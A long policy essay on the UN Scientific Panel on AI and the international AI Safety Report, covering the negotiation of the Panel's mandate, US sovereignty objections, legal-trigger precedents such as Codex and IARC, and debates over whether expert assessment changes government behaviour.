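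Such speeches are weak evidence of motive, since diplomats rarely attack a new UN body in front of its chairs. About thirty countries spoke for themselves at the meeting, alongside regional and other groups, and almost all the speeches were warm. No American speaker appears in the transcript. The terms on which governments agreed to create the Panel are better evidence of their motives.

### The limits in resolution 79/325

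Much of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), reads like a list of limits that make assessment easier for states to accept.

The preamble confines the Panel to the non-military domain. This excludes the subject on which governments are most secretive and the leading AI powers would have had the most to lose. Some security matters remain within the Panel's scope, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. In June, Bengio told the delegates that the Panel had covered AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and other non-state groups.

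The first operative paragraph of the UN resolution limits the Panel to "existing research". The Panel therefore has no mandate to test a company's model, and the resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies or governments. A state with a large AI industry keeps whatever control it had over what its laboratories disclose. The same paragraph requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's.

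Paragraph 10 provides for a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so joining the consensus did not commit any government to higher UN dues. The provision directly limits only what governments pay, but it also bears on sovereignty, because a panel with little money can do less that might trouble a government. In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding meetings like the one the members had held in Madrid in April.

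Finally, no state has committed itself to the Panel permanently. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The first members' terms run until early 2029, so governments could rewrite the mandate before those terms end. The text leaves open what happens if the Assembly decides nothing.

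### How the limits got there

Most of these limits were missing when the negotiations began. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised consultations with governments in January and February, described a more active body whose members would watch for new developments, issue early warnings and start "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacities. None of these tasks appears in the final text.

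The first full draft, or zero draft, followed on 19 March. It still allowed the Panel to produce its assessments by "undertaking analysis", and called for it to identify biases in AI models. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced the draft's operative paragraphs with comments (ICC, 2025). It asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research, and for the removal of the reference to biases. By June the negotiators had made both changes. Governments may well have wanted the same things, so this does not prove that business lobbying caused the changes.

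The negotiators found it harder to agree on who would choose the experts. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed an expert committee of 20 and the General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40. In May a revised draft merged the two into a single panel of 40. CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, reported in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that an independent committee would appoint the members and that governments would nominate half of that committee. Less than three weeks later, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 4 June, replaced this committee with a procedure much like the one the UN later used.

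That draft also introduced most of the other limits: to use existing research, to avoid prescription and to work within existing resources. These were not enough to secure an agreement. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (Global Partners Digital, 2025) reported in mid-June that the G77 and China were not in a position to support the text. They wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and that gave member states the leading role in governing AI. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, objected that the draft gave governments too much say over appointments, and that a non-military limit could exclude systems with serious consequences for human rights.

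Later drafts partly addressed the G77's concerns. The third revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, of 24 June, added "balanced geographic representation", a paragraph on helping countries build their capacities in AI, and a cap on members of the same nationality. It also raised the maximum number of meetings between the co-chairs and the Assembly from one to two a year. Other additions made the Panel more credible rather than easier for states to accept. Candidates would have to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged, and donors' contributions would be public.

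The fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, on 17 July, extended the non-military limit from the resolution itself to all of the Panel's work. It also dropped the requirement to give due consideration to governments' nominees, but the final text restored that requirement.

| | First drafts (February and March 2025) | Revisions (June and July) | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
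| **Tasks** | Assessments, early warnings and targeted research; by March, assessments and "analysis" | Assessments of existing research | Unchanged |
| **Policy advice** | No explicit bar on recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Unchanged |
| **Military uses** | No limit in the operative paragraphs | Outside the scope, in increasingly explicit terms | Outside the scope |
| **Choice of experts** | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Secretary-General recommends 40 members; Assembly appoints them | As in the revisions, with due consideration for governments' nominees |
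| **Support** | A UN secretariat and voluntary contributions | Secretariat support within existing resources | Unchanged |
| **Future of the Panel** | Review at the 82nd session | Review; from 24 June, a possible decision on whether to continue | A possible decision on whether to continue |
| **Joint text on AI governance** | None planned | A chapter in a wider review, then a separate resolution, then a declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

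The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its official record. Under UN practice this means that no state insisted on voting, not that all 193 members were enthusiastic.

Some of the limits have proved looser than they look. The negotiators deleted the word "capabilities" from the list of things the Panel would assess, but its first report discusses at length what AI systems can do, since nobody can explain the risks otherwise. They also deleted a reference to early warnings, yet in June 2026 Uganda's delegate praised the Panel as a global early warning system. A mandate constrains independent experts only as far as someone is prepared to enforce it, and governments have no simple way to enforce this one before the 82nd session.

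### Low cost or low expectations?

Governments may have accepted the Panel because they had little to lose by it, as proponents of joint assessment argue, or because they expected it to change nothing. The adoption alone does not show which, since most of the limits on the Panel reduce both what governments could lose and the effect it is likely to have. For example, a panel that cannot test models is less likely to expose what a government wants to hide, but it also has less to report to everyone else.

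The effort governments put into the negotiations suggests that they were not completely indifferent to the Panel. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the zero draft between 1 April and 12 May, and three of the next version in late May. Governments repeatedly changed their minds about how to select the experts. If they had thought nobody would listen to the Panel, they would have had little reason to care who sat on it or whether it could discuss weapons.

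But this evidence is weaker than it seems. Diplomats also fight over seats for prestige, and over wording because it sets a precedent for the next resolution. The same text also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which states had more obvious political interests, and some of the hard bargaining was about the Dialogue.

A better test is to compare the Panel with something more demanding that the same governments were negotiating at the same time. The 24 June draft also provided for a joint text on AI governance, in the form of a separate resolution. The 17 July draft changed this to a declaration that governments would negotiate and other groups could endorse. By August only consultations on "common understandings" remained, while the Panel's scientific task had hardly changed since 4 June. Governments found it harder to agree on even a non-binding statement of their views on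 AI governance than on a mandate for scientists to assess the evidence. This is probably the best support for the view that assessment is the easiest function to share, although it comes from a single negotiation. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because governments had already promised in the Global Digital Compact to create the Panel, but not to agree on a declaration.

Low expectations of the Panel are a poor explanation for why the G77 accepted it, since the group asked it for more than its mandate allows. G77 members seem to have hoped the Panel would have an effect, but mainly on the behaviour of richer countries and technology companies. Low expectations more plausibly explain acceptance by states with large AI industries, which had more to lose from an effective panel and less to learn from it.

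In August 2025, states accepted a form of assessment without most of the parts they might have found hard to accept. This does not show that they would have accepted the body described in February, with its early warnings and its own research, or that every form of assessment is easy for states to accept. States also agreed on the Panel's terms but not on its members, and in a February 2026 statement the G77 regretted that the Assembly had to vote on the membership.

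## The view that assessment also costs sovereignty

The United States let the General Assembly create the UN Panel without a vote in August 2025. Less than six months later, it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members and voted against them. Its representative said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind". On this view, even a panel without powers can reduce a government's freedom to decide.

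### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

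Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and was concerned that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

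The Panel cannot regulate anything, and the United States had ceded no authority to it, so much of this objection is wrong if taken literally. The objection makes more sense if the Panel is the first stage of something larger. Lovelace spoke of the Panel together with the Dialogue, where governments discuss its report each year. At the same meeting, the G77's representative recalled her group's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. A government that doesn't want such frameworks has some reason to oppose the body that would supply the evidence for them. The Panel gave this suspicion some support in July, when it called a UN-based platform for dialogue a promising option in its first report.

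The complaint about transparency is harder to judge. António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates after the open call, but that doesn't show why the reviewers preferred some candidates to others.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the Panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but it objected to one of the 40 members, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The members have promised to be independent, but that is unlikely to reassure a country at war with the state that nominated one of them.

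On the same afternoon, the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects and investigates the UN's own organisations. The United States evidently does not object to international inspection of the UN itself.

### Other American refusals

Nine days before the vote, the second Safety Report came out without American backing. The first edition had named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The department did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the content or did not want to join an international document. About thirty countries and international organisations backed the report, and it appeared on time.

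The withdrawal from the two environmental bodies was more formal. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump told all federal departments and agencies to take immediate steps to leave 66 organisations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC and IPBES under "Non-United Nations Organizations". It gives the same reason for all the listed bodies, that membership is contrary to American interests. The order binds government agencies, so it does not stop a university scientist from writing for the IPCC.

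The administration gave more detailed reasons elsewhere, but again for the 66 bodies as a group. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House complained of global governance, wasted money, and organisations that "often criticize U.S. policies". In the Washington Examiner's *Rubio defends Trump withdrawal from 66 international orgs*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the president would not let such bodies limit national sovereignty or energy independence. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Rubio also described the listed organisations as redundant, mismanaged or ineffective.

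The United States gave so many reasons for leaving so many bodies that the list is poor evidence of why it left any one of them. The list includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which can hardly have threatened American independence. The omissions are more informative. They include UNSCEAR, which does for radiation much of what the IPCC does for climate, and the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, which founded the IPCC. The administration's review was still going on, so the United States may yet leave these bodies too. But so far its withdrawals fit a dislike of particular conclusions at least as well as an objection to joint assessment. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, also connect the IPCC decision with the president's views on global warming.

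The memorandum weakens one argument for the other side, which relies on the fact that the United States used to take part in the IPCC while refusing international control of emissions. The 7 January list also includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which governments negotiate on emissions. Trump therefore rejected the science panel and the treaty in a single order, which shows that a government can stop treating the two separately even after doing so for decades.

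AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also linked AI to climate change, saying that the same people who now warn that AI will kill everyone had predicted death from global warming within 12 years.

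These two objections need different answers. One is that foreigners should not control American technology, and a panel without powers can answer it by pointing to its mandate. The other is that the experts are wrong. A government that believes this will think an official assessment gives authority to a mistake, and no change to the panel's mandate will satisfy it.

### What a finding lets others demand

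A finding can harm a state's interests even if it has no legal force, because other governments can base demands on it. The UN Panel's figure for the American share of AI computing power is only descriptive, but the poorer countries that want access can use it to argue for sharing. The United States would then have to give something up or refuse in public.

Shortly before Trump's speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China, whose companies develop most of the systems that the measures would restrict, did not sign. It is unclear whether the Panel's July report influenced the call. Still, a government facing such demands would prefer that its critics not have a UN document to cite.

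This probably does not count as a loss of sovereignty. If sovereignty means control over one's own decisions, the United States lost none in September, since Trump simply refused. If the embarrassment of refusing also counts, so must the embarrassment that newspaper investigations and foreign universities regularly cause governments. Objectors could answer that an official panel differs from a newspaper because governments created it. A government that helped appoint the experts finds it harder to dismiss them as activists.

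That would be a sensible reason for the United States to withhold its name from the Safety Report. A government that has never endorsed an assessment can reject its findings without contradicting itself. However, experts can still publish the assessment and other governments can still cite it, while the absent government loses whatever influence it had over the content. Refusing to take part is therefore a rather poor way to protect sovereignty, especially for a country that employs many of the leading scientists and could probably have improved the text.

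### When a finding acquires legal force

The objection is much stronger when a legal rule turns an expert finding into an obligation. No such rule seems to apply to the UN Panel or the Safety Report so far, but two older bodies show how this can happen.

In 1963 the UN's food and health agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission to write international food standards. A separate committee of scientists assesses the safety of substances such as additives and veterinary drugs, and the Commission's member governments decide whether to adopt a standard based on that advice. For three decades each government could choose whether to accept a Codex standard at home.

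This changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) came into being. The agreement covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. It makes Codex standards the reference point for food safety:

- Members must base their rules on international standards where these exist.
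- If a member's rule conforms to the standard, the agreement presumes that the rule is lawful.
- A member may choose stricter protection, but must then be able to justify it scientifically, with an assessment of the risk.

A dispute over beef soon tested the new rules. The European Community had banned growth hormones for cattle and, from 1989, imports of meat from treated animals, which hurt American and Canadian farmers. The scientific committee that advises Codex had concluded that the hormones' residues were safe if farmers used the hormones properly. In 1991 the Codex Commission nevertheless refused to adopt standards that would have allowed the hormones. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, it adopted standards for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The scientists' advice was the same as in 1991, but the vote now had consequences in trade law.

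The United States complained to the WTO about Europe's ban in 1996, and Canada followed. The first panel decided that a rule "based on" a Codex standard had to conform to it. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned that reading, saying it could not lightly assume that sovereign states had meant to accept the heavier obligation. Europe still lost, because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban, and in 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against European exports worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against exports worth 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year.

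The hormone case supports the objectors, but it is easy to overstate. Europe also lost over a sixth hormone for which no Codex standard existed, so it might have lost even without the 1995 vote. Europe kept its ban, but it lost the freedom to do so without giving reasons that trade judges would accept, and it had to pay because it lacked such reasons. Governments have taken Codex votes seriously since then. In 2012 they approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by only 69 votes to 67.

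Under the Codex trigger, governments must at least vote before the scientists' advice has legal consequences. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, shows what can happen without such a vote. IARC convenes scientists to judge whether a substance can cause cancer, but it does not estimate how likely cancer is at the doses people normally encounter.

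In 1986 California voters approved Proposition 65, which requires the state to keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer. A reference in the state's labour code puts substances that IARC identifies as carcinogenic on this list, whether or not California's officials agree. Businesses with ten or more employees must then warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is too small to pose a significant risk. A business that fails to warn them faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can bring the case.

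IARC classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. California listed it as a carcinogen in July 2017, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it unlikely to cause cancer. Monsanto, which sold the best-known glyphosate product, argued in state court that California had unlawfully handed power to an unelected foreign body. An appeal court rejected this argument in 2018, finding that the voters had chosen the policy and left only the technical fact-finding to IARC. Federal courts later blocked the cancer warning for glyphosate on free-speech grounds, but the chemical stayed on the list.

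In both cases the loss of control came from a law that someone with the authority had approved, as defenders of assessment can fairly point out. WTO members accepted the SPS Agreement and Californians voted for Proposition 65, but they did so long after the scientific work had begun. Codex was 32 years old when the SPS Agreement took effect, and IARC was 21 when California voted. A government that joined either body at the start could not have known what legal effects its findings would later have. It might also have no say in the law that creates those effects. Washington never approved Proposition 65, and a foreign manufacturer must comply with it to sell in California.

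The European Union already has a legal trigger for AI that relies on its own experts. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, and the Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. A future law could refer to the UN Panel in the same way, but at present it would have little to cite. IARC places each substance in a defined category, which a statute can name, whereas the UN Panel writes that a risk "grows significantly". A government worried about triggers should probably watch for whether the Panel starts to classify models or capabilities.

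### Evidence that companies and security agencies hold

Assessment can also reduce a state's control over information. Companies hold much of the important evidence on advanced AI, and some of it has military or intelligence value. The better the UN Panel wants its assessment to be, the more it will need access that its mandate does not provide, and the more its work will resemble inspection.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows how sensitive assessment is, even between allies. It relies on voluntary arrangements with developers to test advanced models before release, and the United States encouraged these arrangements for a time. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the American institute planned to work with the British one on safety feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

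American policy became more restrictive in 2026. An executive order in June provided for voluntary previews of certain models by the US government before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. The threshold for including a model is classified. On 12 June the administration went further and barred all non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied to foreign employees of American companies and to allied cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration lifted the ban within three weeks.

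On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed the story, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and justified the policy by saying "Because they're American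 companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is less clear whether the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, since it did so more than three weeks before the story broke.

The administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models before release. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

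This episode is useful to the objectors mainly as a comparison. Britain is one of America's closest allies, its institute had tested the companies' models for years, and its results help protect American users too. If Washington was prepared to interrupt even that relationship over security, it will hardly give unreleased models to a UN body with Russian and Chinese members. The stated worry was also reasonable, because some of the new models are good at finding weaknesses in software, and anyone who receives one early could use it before the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them.

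The United States, however, did not lose any control. It stopped the sharing with a request and resumed it when it chose. Voluntary access does not reduce the sovereignty of the state where the developers are based, because that state can end it. Access would reduce sovereignty only if it became an obligation, which nobody has imposed on the United States. Britain lacked control in September, since the quality of its testing depended on a decision in Washington. A UN panel that depended on American goodwill for its evidence would be in the same position, and its readers might reasonably ask what it had not been allowed to see.

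### Is the problem the UN, or one administration?

Supporters of assessment can attribute the American objections to the UN's role as host or to Trump's presidency. If either explanation is right, the objections reveal little about assessment in general.

Lovelace's speech supports the first reply. She objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and offered American support for "like-minded nations" working together. But the Safety Report is not a UN project, and the United States declined to back it too. The IPCC and IPBES are also counterexamples, at least by the administration's own classification. Even so, China nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and has members on the UN Panel, so the worry about authoritarian influence could apply to both. Washington might well support an assessment confined to allies, which could probably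 use more confidential evidence but would do less to persuade China.

The second reply is stronger. The Biden administration supported international work on AI safety, and American backing for the first Safety Report dates largely from its time in office. The report came out nine days after Trump's inauguration, so it is weak evidence of what his administration would accept. August 2025 is a better test, because Trump had then been in office for seven months. His diplomats could have demanded a vote on the resolution that created the Panel, as they did on its members the following February, but they didn't. The mandate alone, with its limits on military subjects and on recommendations, seems not to have been enough to make the United States vote no. By February the Panel had 40 named members and the administration had decided to leave dozens of international bodies, and either change might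 explain the new position.

However, European governments have also objected to the power of expert findings. They complained about the hormone standards, which the United States wanted the WTO to enforce. Countries tend to notice that an assessment limits their sovereignty when it goes against them. Joint assessment of AI will therefore probably meet resistance after Trump too, from whichever governments its findings embarrass, possibly including some of the 117 that voted for the Panel.

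The talks between the United States and China are the most interesting test of this view, because American officials say they fear China's influence. The two governments were already discussing a channel for AI concerns when Trump spoke in September, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The administration is evidently willing to discuss the dangers of AI with an authoritarian rival.

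In a dialogue between two governments, though, each side chooses its own delegates, decides what to disclose and can veto any joint statement. With a panel of independent experts, a government can no longer choose who takes part or veto what they publish. The American record in 2026 is consistent with a government that is willing to discuss AI risk as long as it keeps those two powers. That is an objection about sovereignty, even if the Trump administration has often presented it as an objection to regulation, which the Panel has no power to impose.

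## Two views on whether assessment without authority matters

Governments that bargain over who writes an assessment presumably expect somebody to act on it. Sceptics think they are usually wrong. They argue that a state that learns more about a danger will still avoid expensive measures, especially if its rivals might not take them. Defenders reply that assessment works indirectly and often slowly, by changing what officials believe and helping people who already want their government to act.

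### Why information may leave incentives unchanged

Even if a government accepted every sentence of the Safety Report, longer safety testing would still delay its own companies' products. If other countries did not follow, that country alone would face the delay, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk. The government can learn from the report how large the danger is, but the report doesn't change the drawbacks of acting or what other countries are likely to do. Game theorists have studied when better knowledge can alter this calculation, but sceptics can also point to history.

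In *Ozone and climate* (2006), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann argued that ambitious policy does not require consensus among scientists. By his account, governments agreed on ambitious limits for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while the science was still uncertain, but their climate agreements were much more modest despite a broad scientific consensus. He concluded that pressure from leading countries and a public expectation that governments would act mattered more.

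The idea that policy follows naturally from knowledge is often called the "linear model". Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate governance*, calls it a myth and points to the economics of ozone depletion and climate change. Five companies in four countries dominated production of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. Greenhouse gases come from energy, transport, housing and farming in every country. American CFC producers also had a commercial reason to want international rules, because the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and their European competitors faced no such ban.

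AI has something in common with both cases. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced systems, so only a few governments would need to regulate them. But these governments expect AI to matter to their whole economies, as fossil fuels do, and no safe, cheap substitute is available. If Grundmann is right about costs, the small number of producers would make an agreement easier to organise but wouldn't make governments much keener to sign one.

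However, the two cases differ so much in cost that comparing them cannot show how much scientific agreement would have mattered if the costs had been similar. The comparison suggests that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for ambitious policy, but it does not show that knowledge has no effect. Nobody would have restricted CFCs if two chemists had not proposed in 1974 that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, Grundmann gives much of the credit for the restrictions to scientists who campaigned in public while the evidence was incomplete. His work therefore gives more reason to act before experts agree than to disregard what they say.

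### Waiting for the next report

Some sceptics also think that governments can use assessment as a substitute for action. A government accused of neglecting AI risk can point to the panel it helped create, and it can always wait for the next report. The UN Panel, for example, has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027.

Companies can use the same tactic. In 1975 the chemical company DuPont promised in a full-page New York Times advertisement to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard through ozone depletion. As Grundmann recounts, it then spent years insisting that such evidence did not exist. But the promise also constrained DuPont. After scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the company signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls. This is a reason to ask a government that wants more evidence on AI which finding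 would be enough. Others could then hold it to its answer, and a refusal to answer would suggest that a lack of evidence was not the obstacle.

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz blames scientists as well as politicians for the delay. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) describes serving on a US National Research Council committee that was writing about climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. The committee's draft warned that more research might not reduce the uncertainty of climate projections in the near future. Reviewers objected, and the committee learned that the council would not publish the report unless the passages they objected to were removed. The final version did not discuss what uncertainty meant, and the word no longer appeared in the title.

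This is one participant's account of one committee, but the motive is easy to understand. Scientists depend on governments for research funding, and admitting that more research may not settle a question weakens the case for funding it. The Safety Report at least warns governments, in its discussion of the evidence dilemma, that waiting for more evidence can also be dangerous.

### More research can mean more to argue with

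Sarewitz's main argument is more radical. He accepts that scientists do their job well and thinks this is part of the problem. Research on a subject like climate change produces an enormous number of sound findings, and there is no neutral way to add them up. People therefore select the findings that seem important in light of their values, so opposing sides can each make a scientifically respectable case. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

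Opposing sides could both use the evidence on AI and jobs in the UN Panel's report to support their positions without misquoting it. A minister who opposes regulation can cite the Danish data, which show almost no effect, and a trade union can cite the decline in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations.

An assessment may not settle such a dispute even when both sides asked for it. In one of Sarewitz's examples, oceanographers wanted to measure ocean warming by sending sound long distances underwater, and biologists feared the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council studied the question but could neither confirm the harm nor entirely rule it out. The oceanographers read the study as permission to proceed, while the biologists thought it proved them right. Governments may well react similarly to reports that AI developers cannot rule out their models helping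 a novice build a biological weapon.

Sarewitz suspects that the division of science into disciplines makes such quarrels worse. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A crop geneticist dismissed the paper because of its laboratory methods. A researcher who studied how genes move through the environment also found flaws in it, but thought part of it was well supported and important. Both could have reached these judgements honestly and without being paid to. The UN Panel's members come from very different fields, and some of their disagreements may likewise be more about what is important than about what is true.

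Sarewitz also argues that uncertainty tends to grow with the political stakes. In 1985 American seismologists gave a 95% probability that a moderate earthquake would strike a thinly populated part of California by 1993. None had happened by the end of 2003. He thinks experts would never have expressed, or agreed on, such confidence about an earthquake in San Francisco.

His best example is the American plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the site's safety depended partly on how fast water moved through the rock. For more than a decade, scientists working for the Department of Energy, which wanted to build the repository, estimated the flow at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Outside reviewers then pressed the department to dig a tunnel. Rock samples from the tunnel contained traces of atmospheric nuclear tests, which meant that some water had travelled 300 metres down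 in less than 50 years. Outside experts widened the range to 1 to 30 millimetres a year. In 2002 Congress and President Bush nevertheless allowed the project to apply for a licence because, in Sarewitz's view, a party sympathetic to nuclear power now controlled the decision.

The decision supports the sceptics, since politicians acted as the uncertainty grew. But the research seems more useful than Sarewitz allows. The earlier range was narrow and probably wrong, and closer study widened it. Knowing that can help a government decide where to bury nuclear waste, even if the extra research makes agreement harder.

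Sarewitz would like politicians to debate their values openly before they ask scientists for help. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 American presidential election, which was decided by a certified margin of 537 votes in Florida, with more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. He thinks a panel of experts could have argued about those ballots for years. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the result. AI also raises questions that evidence cannot settle, such as how much risk to accept for faster economic growth. But Sarewitz concedes that some controversies exist only because research revealed the problem. Voters could not have debated climate change before anyone had detected it, and some dangers of AI are likewise hard to see without technical tests.

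A more recent criticism is that the available evidence on AI doesn't fit the decisions governments have to make. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it difficult to set risk thresholds, rank safeguards or compare policies. Nuclear engineers can break a possible reactor accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system.

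Jackson and colleagues want better models of risk and do not oppose assessment, but much of the literature they criticise appears in both panels' summaries. A minister who reads that a risk "grows significantly" cannot tell whether it justifies delaying a product by six months. On this view, governments may fail to use the reports simply because no particular decision follows from them.

### Changing what a government thinks it wants

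Defenders can accept most of these points, but they reject the sceptics' assumption that a government knows its interests before the experts report.

Their best-known theorist is the political scientist Peter Haas, who in 1992 described the influence of "epistemic communities". These are networks of experts with recognised competence in a subject who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a broad policy aim. In his account, officials who face an unfamiliar problem and don't know which policy would serve their country turn to experts for an explanation. If the experts belong to the same network, officials in several countries hear much the same explanation. Some of the experts also take posts in ministries. Governments then come to see their interests differently, and their policies grow more alike without an order from any international body.

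Suppose a country with no AI industry regards the safety of advanced models as a matter for Washington and Beijing. One of its officials reads in an international assessment that AI systems can find software flaws that have gone unnoticed for decades. She knows that the country's hospitals run old software, and warns her minister. The government now has a reason to pay for repairs and to press the developers' home countries to make sure such models are released carefully. These steps are no easier than before, but the government now expects more harm from doing nothing.

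Haas's theory depends on experts agreeing about causes. They may agree enough about cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether AI could escape human control. If Haas is right, joint assessment should change how governments see their interests on cyberattacks sooner than on loss of control.

In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), Haas argued that scientists have more influence when they reach agreement at some distance from politics and discuss it with governments and the public afterwards. This conflicts with the idea that governments are more likely to use findings they helped to write.

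### Helping people who already want action

A report can also strengthen one side of a dispute within a government, even if it persuades nobody on the other side. For example, a science ministry might ask for money to test AI models and be refused by the finance ministry. If an official international report then finds that governments depend on developers for test data, the science ministry can ask again with better evidence. The finance ministry may still refuse, but it can no longer dismiss the problem as one department's opinion.

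Courts could use an assessment even if no law required anyone to act on its findings. In many legal systems, whether a company was negligent depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. If a model caused an accident, the injured person's lawyer could cite the Safety Report's warning about the "evaluation gap" to argue that the developer should not have relied only on pre-release tests. A judge would decide how much weight to give the warning. Even a few successful claims could make developers more careful in countries whose parliaments had not acted.

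Insurers might react before the courts do. An insurer that reads about a new kind of AI-assisted fraud can charge more for cover, require extra precautions or refuse to cover the losses. But it needs numbers to set a price. Jackson and colleagues describe an existing method for cyber risk that combines how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. Its designers had human attackers in mind, and it does not work well for AI systems that act on their own. A qualitative report would therefore probably lead insurers to exclude AI losses more often than to price them. Exclusion would still put some pressure on companies, since they would bear the losses themselves.

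The simplest use of an assessment is for campaigners to cite it when they press governments to act. A children's charity, for example, can quote the UN Panel's estimate of how many children have appeared in sexualised deepfakes and ask a minister what the government will do about it. The minister cannot easily dismiss the figure as propaganda if the government voted to appoint the Panel.

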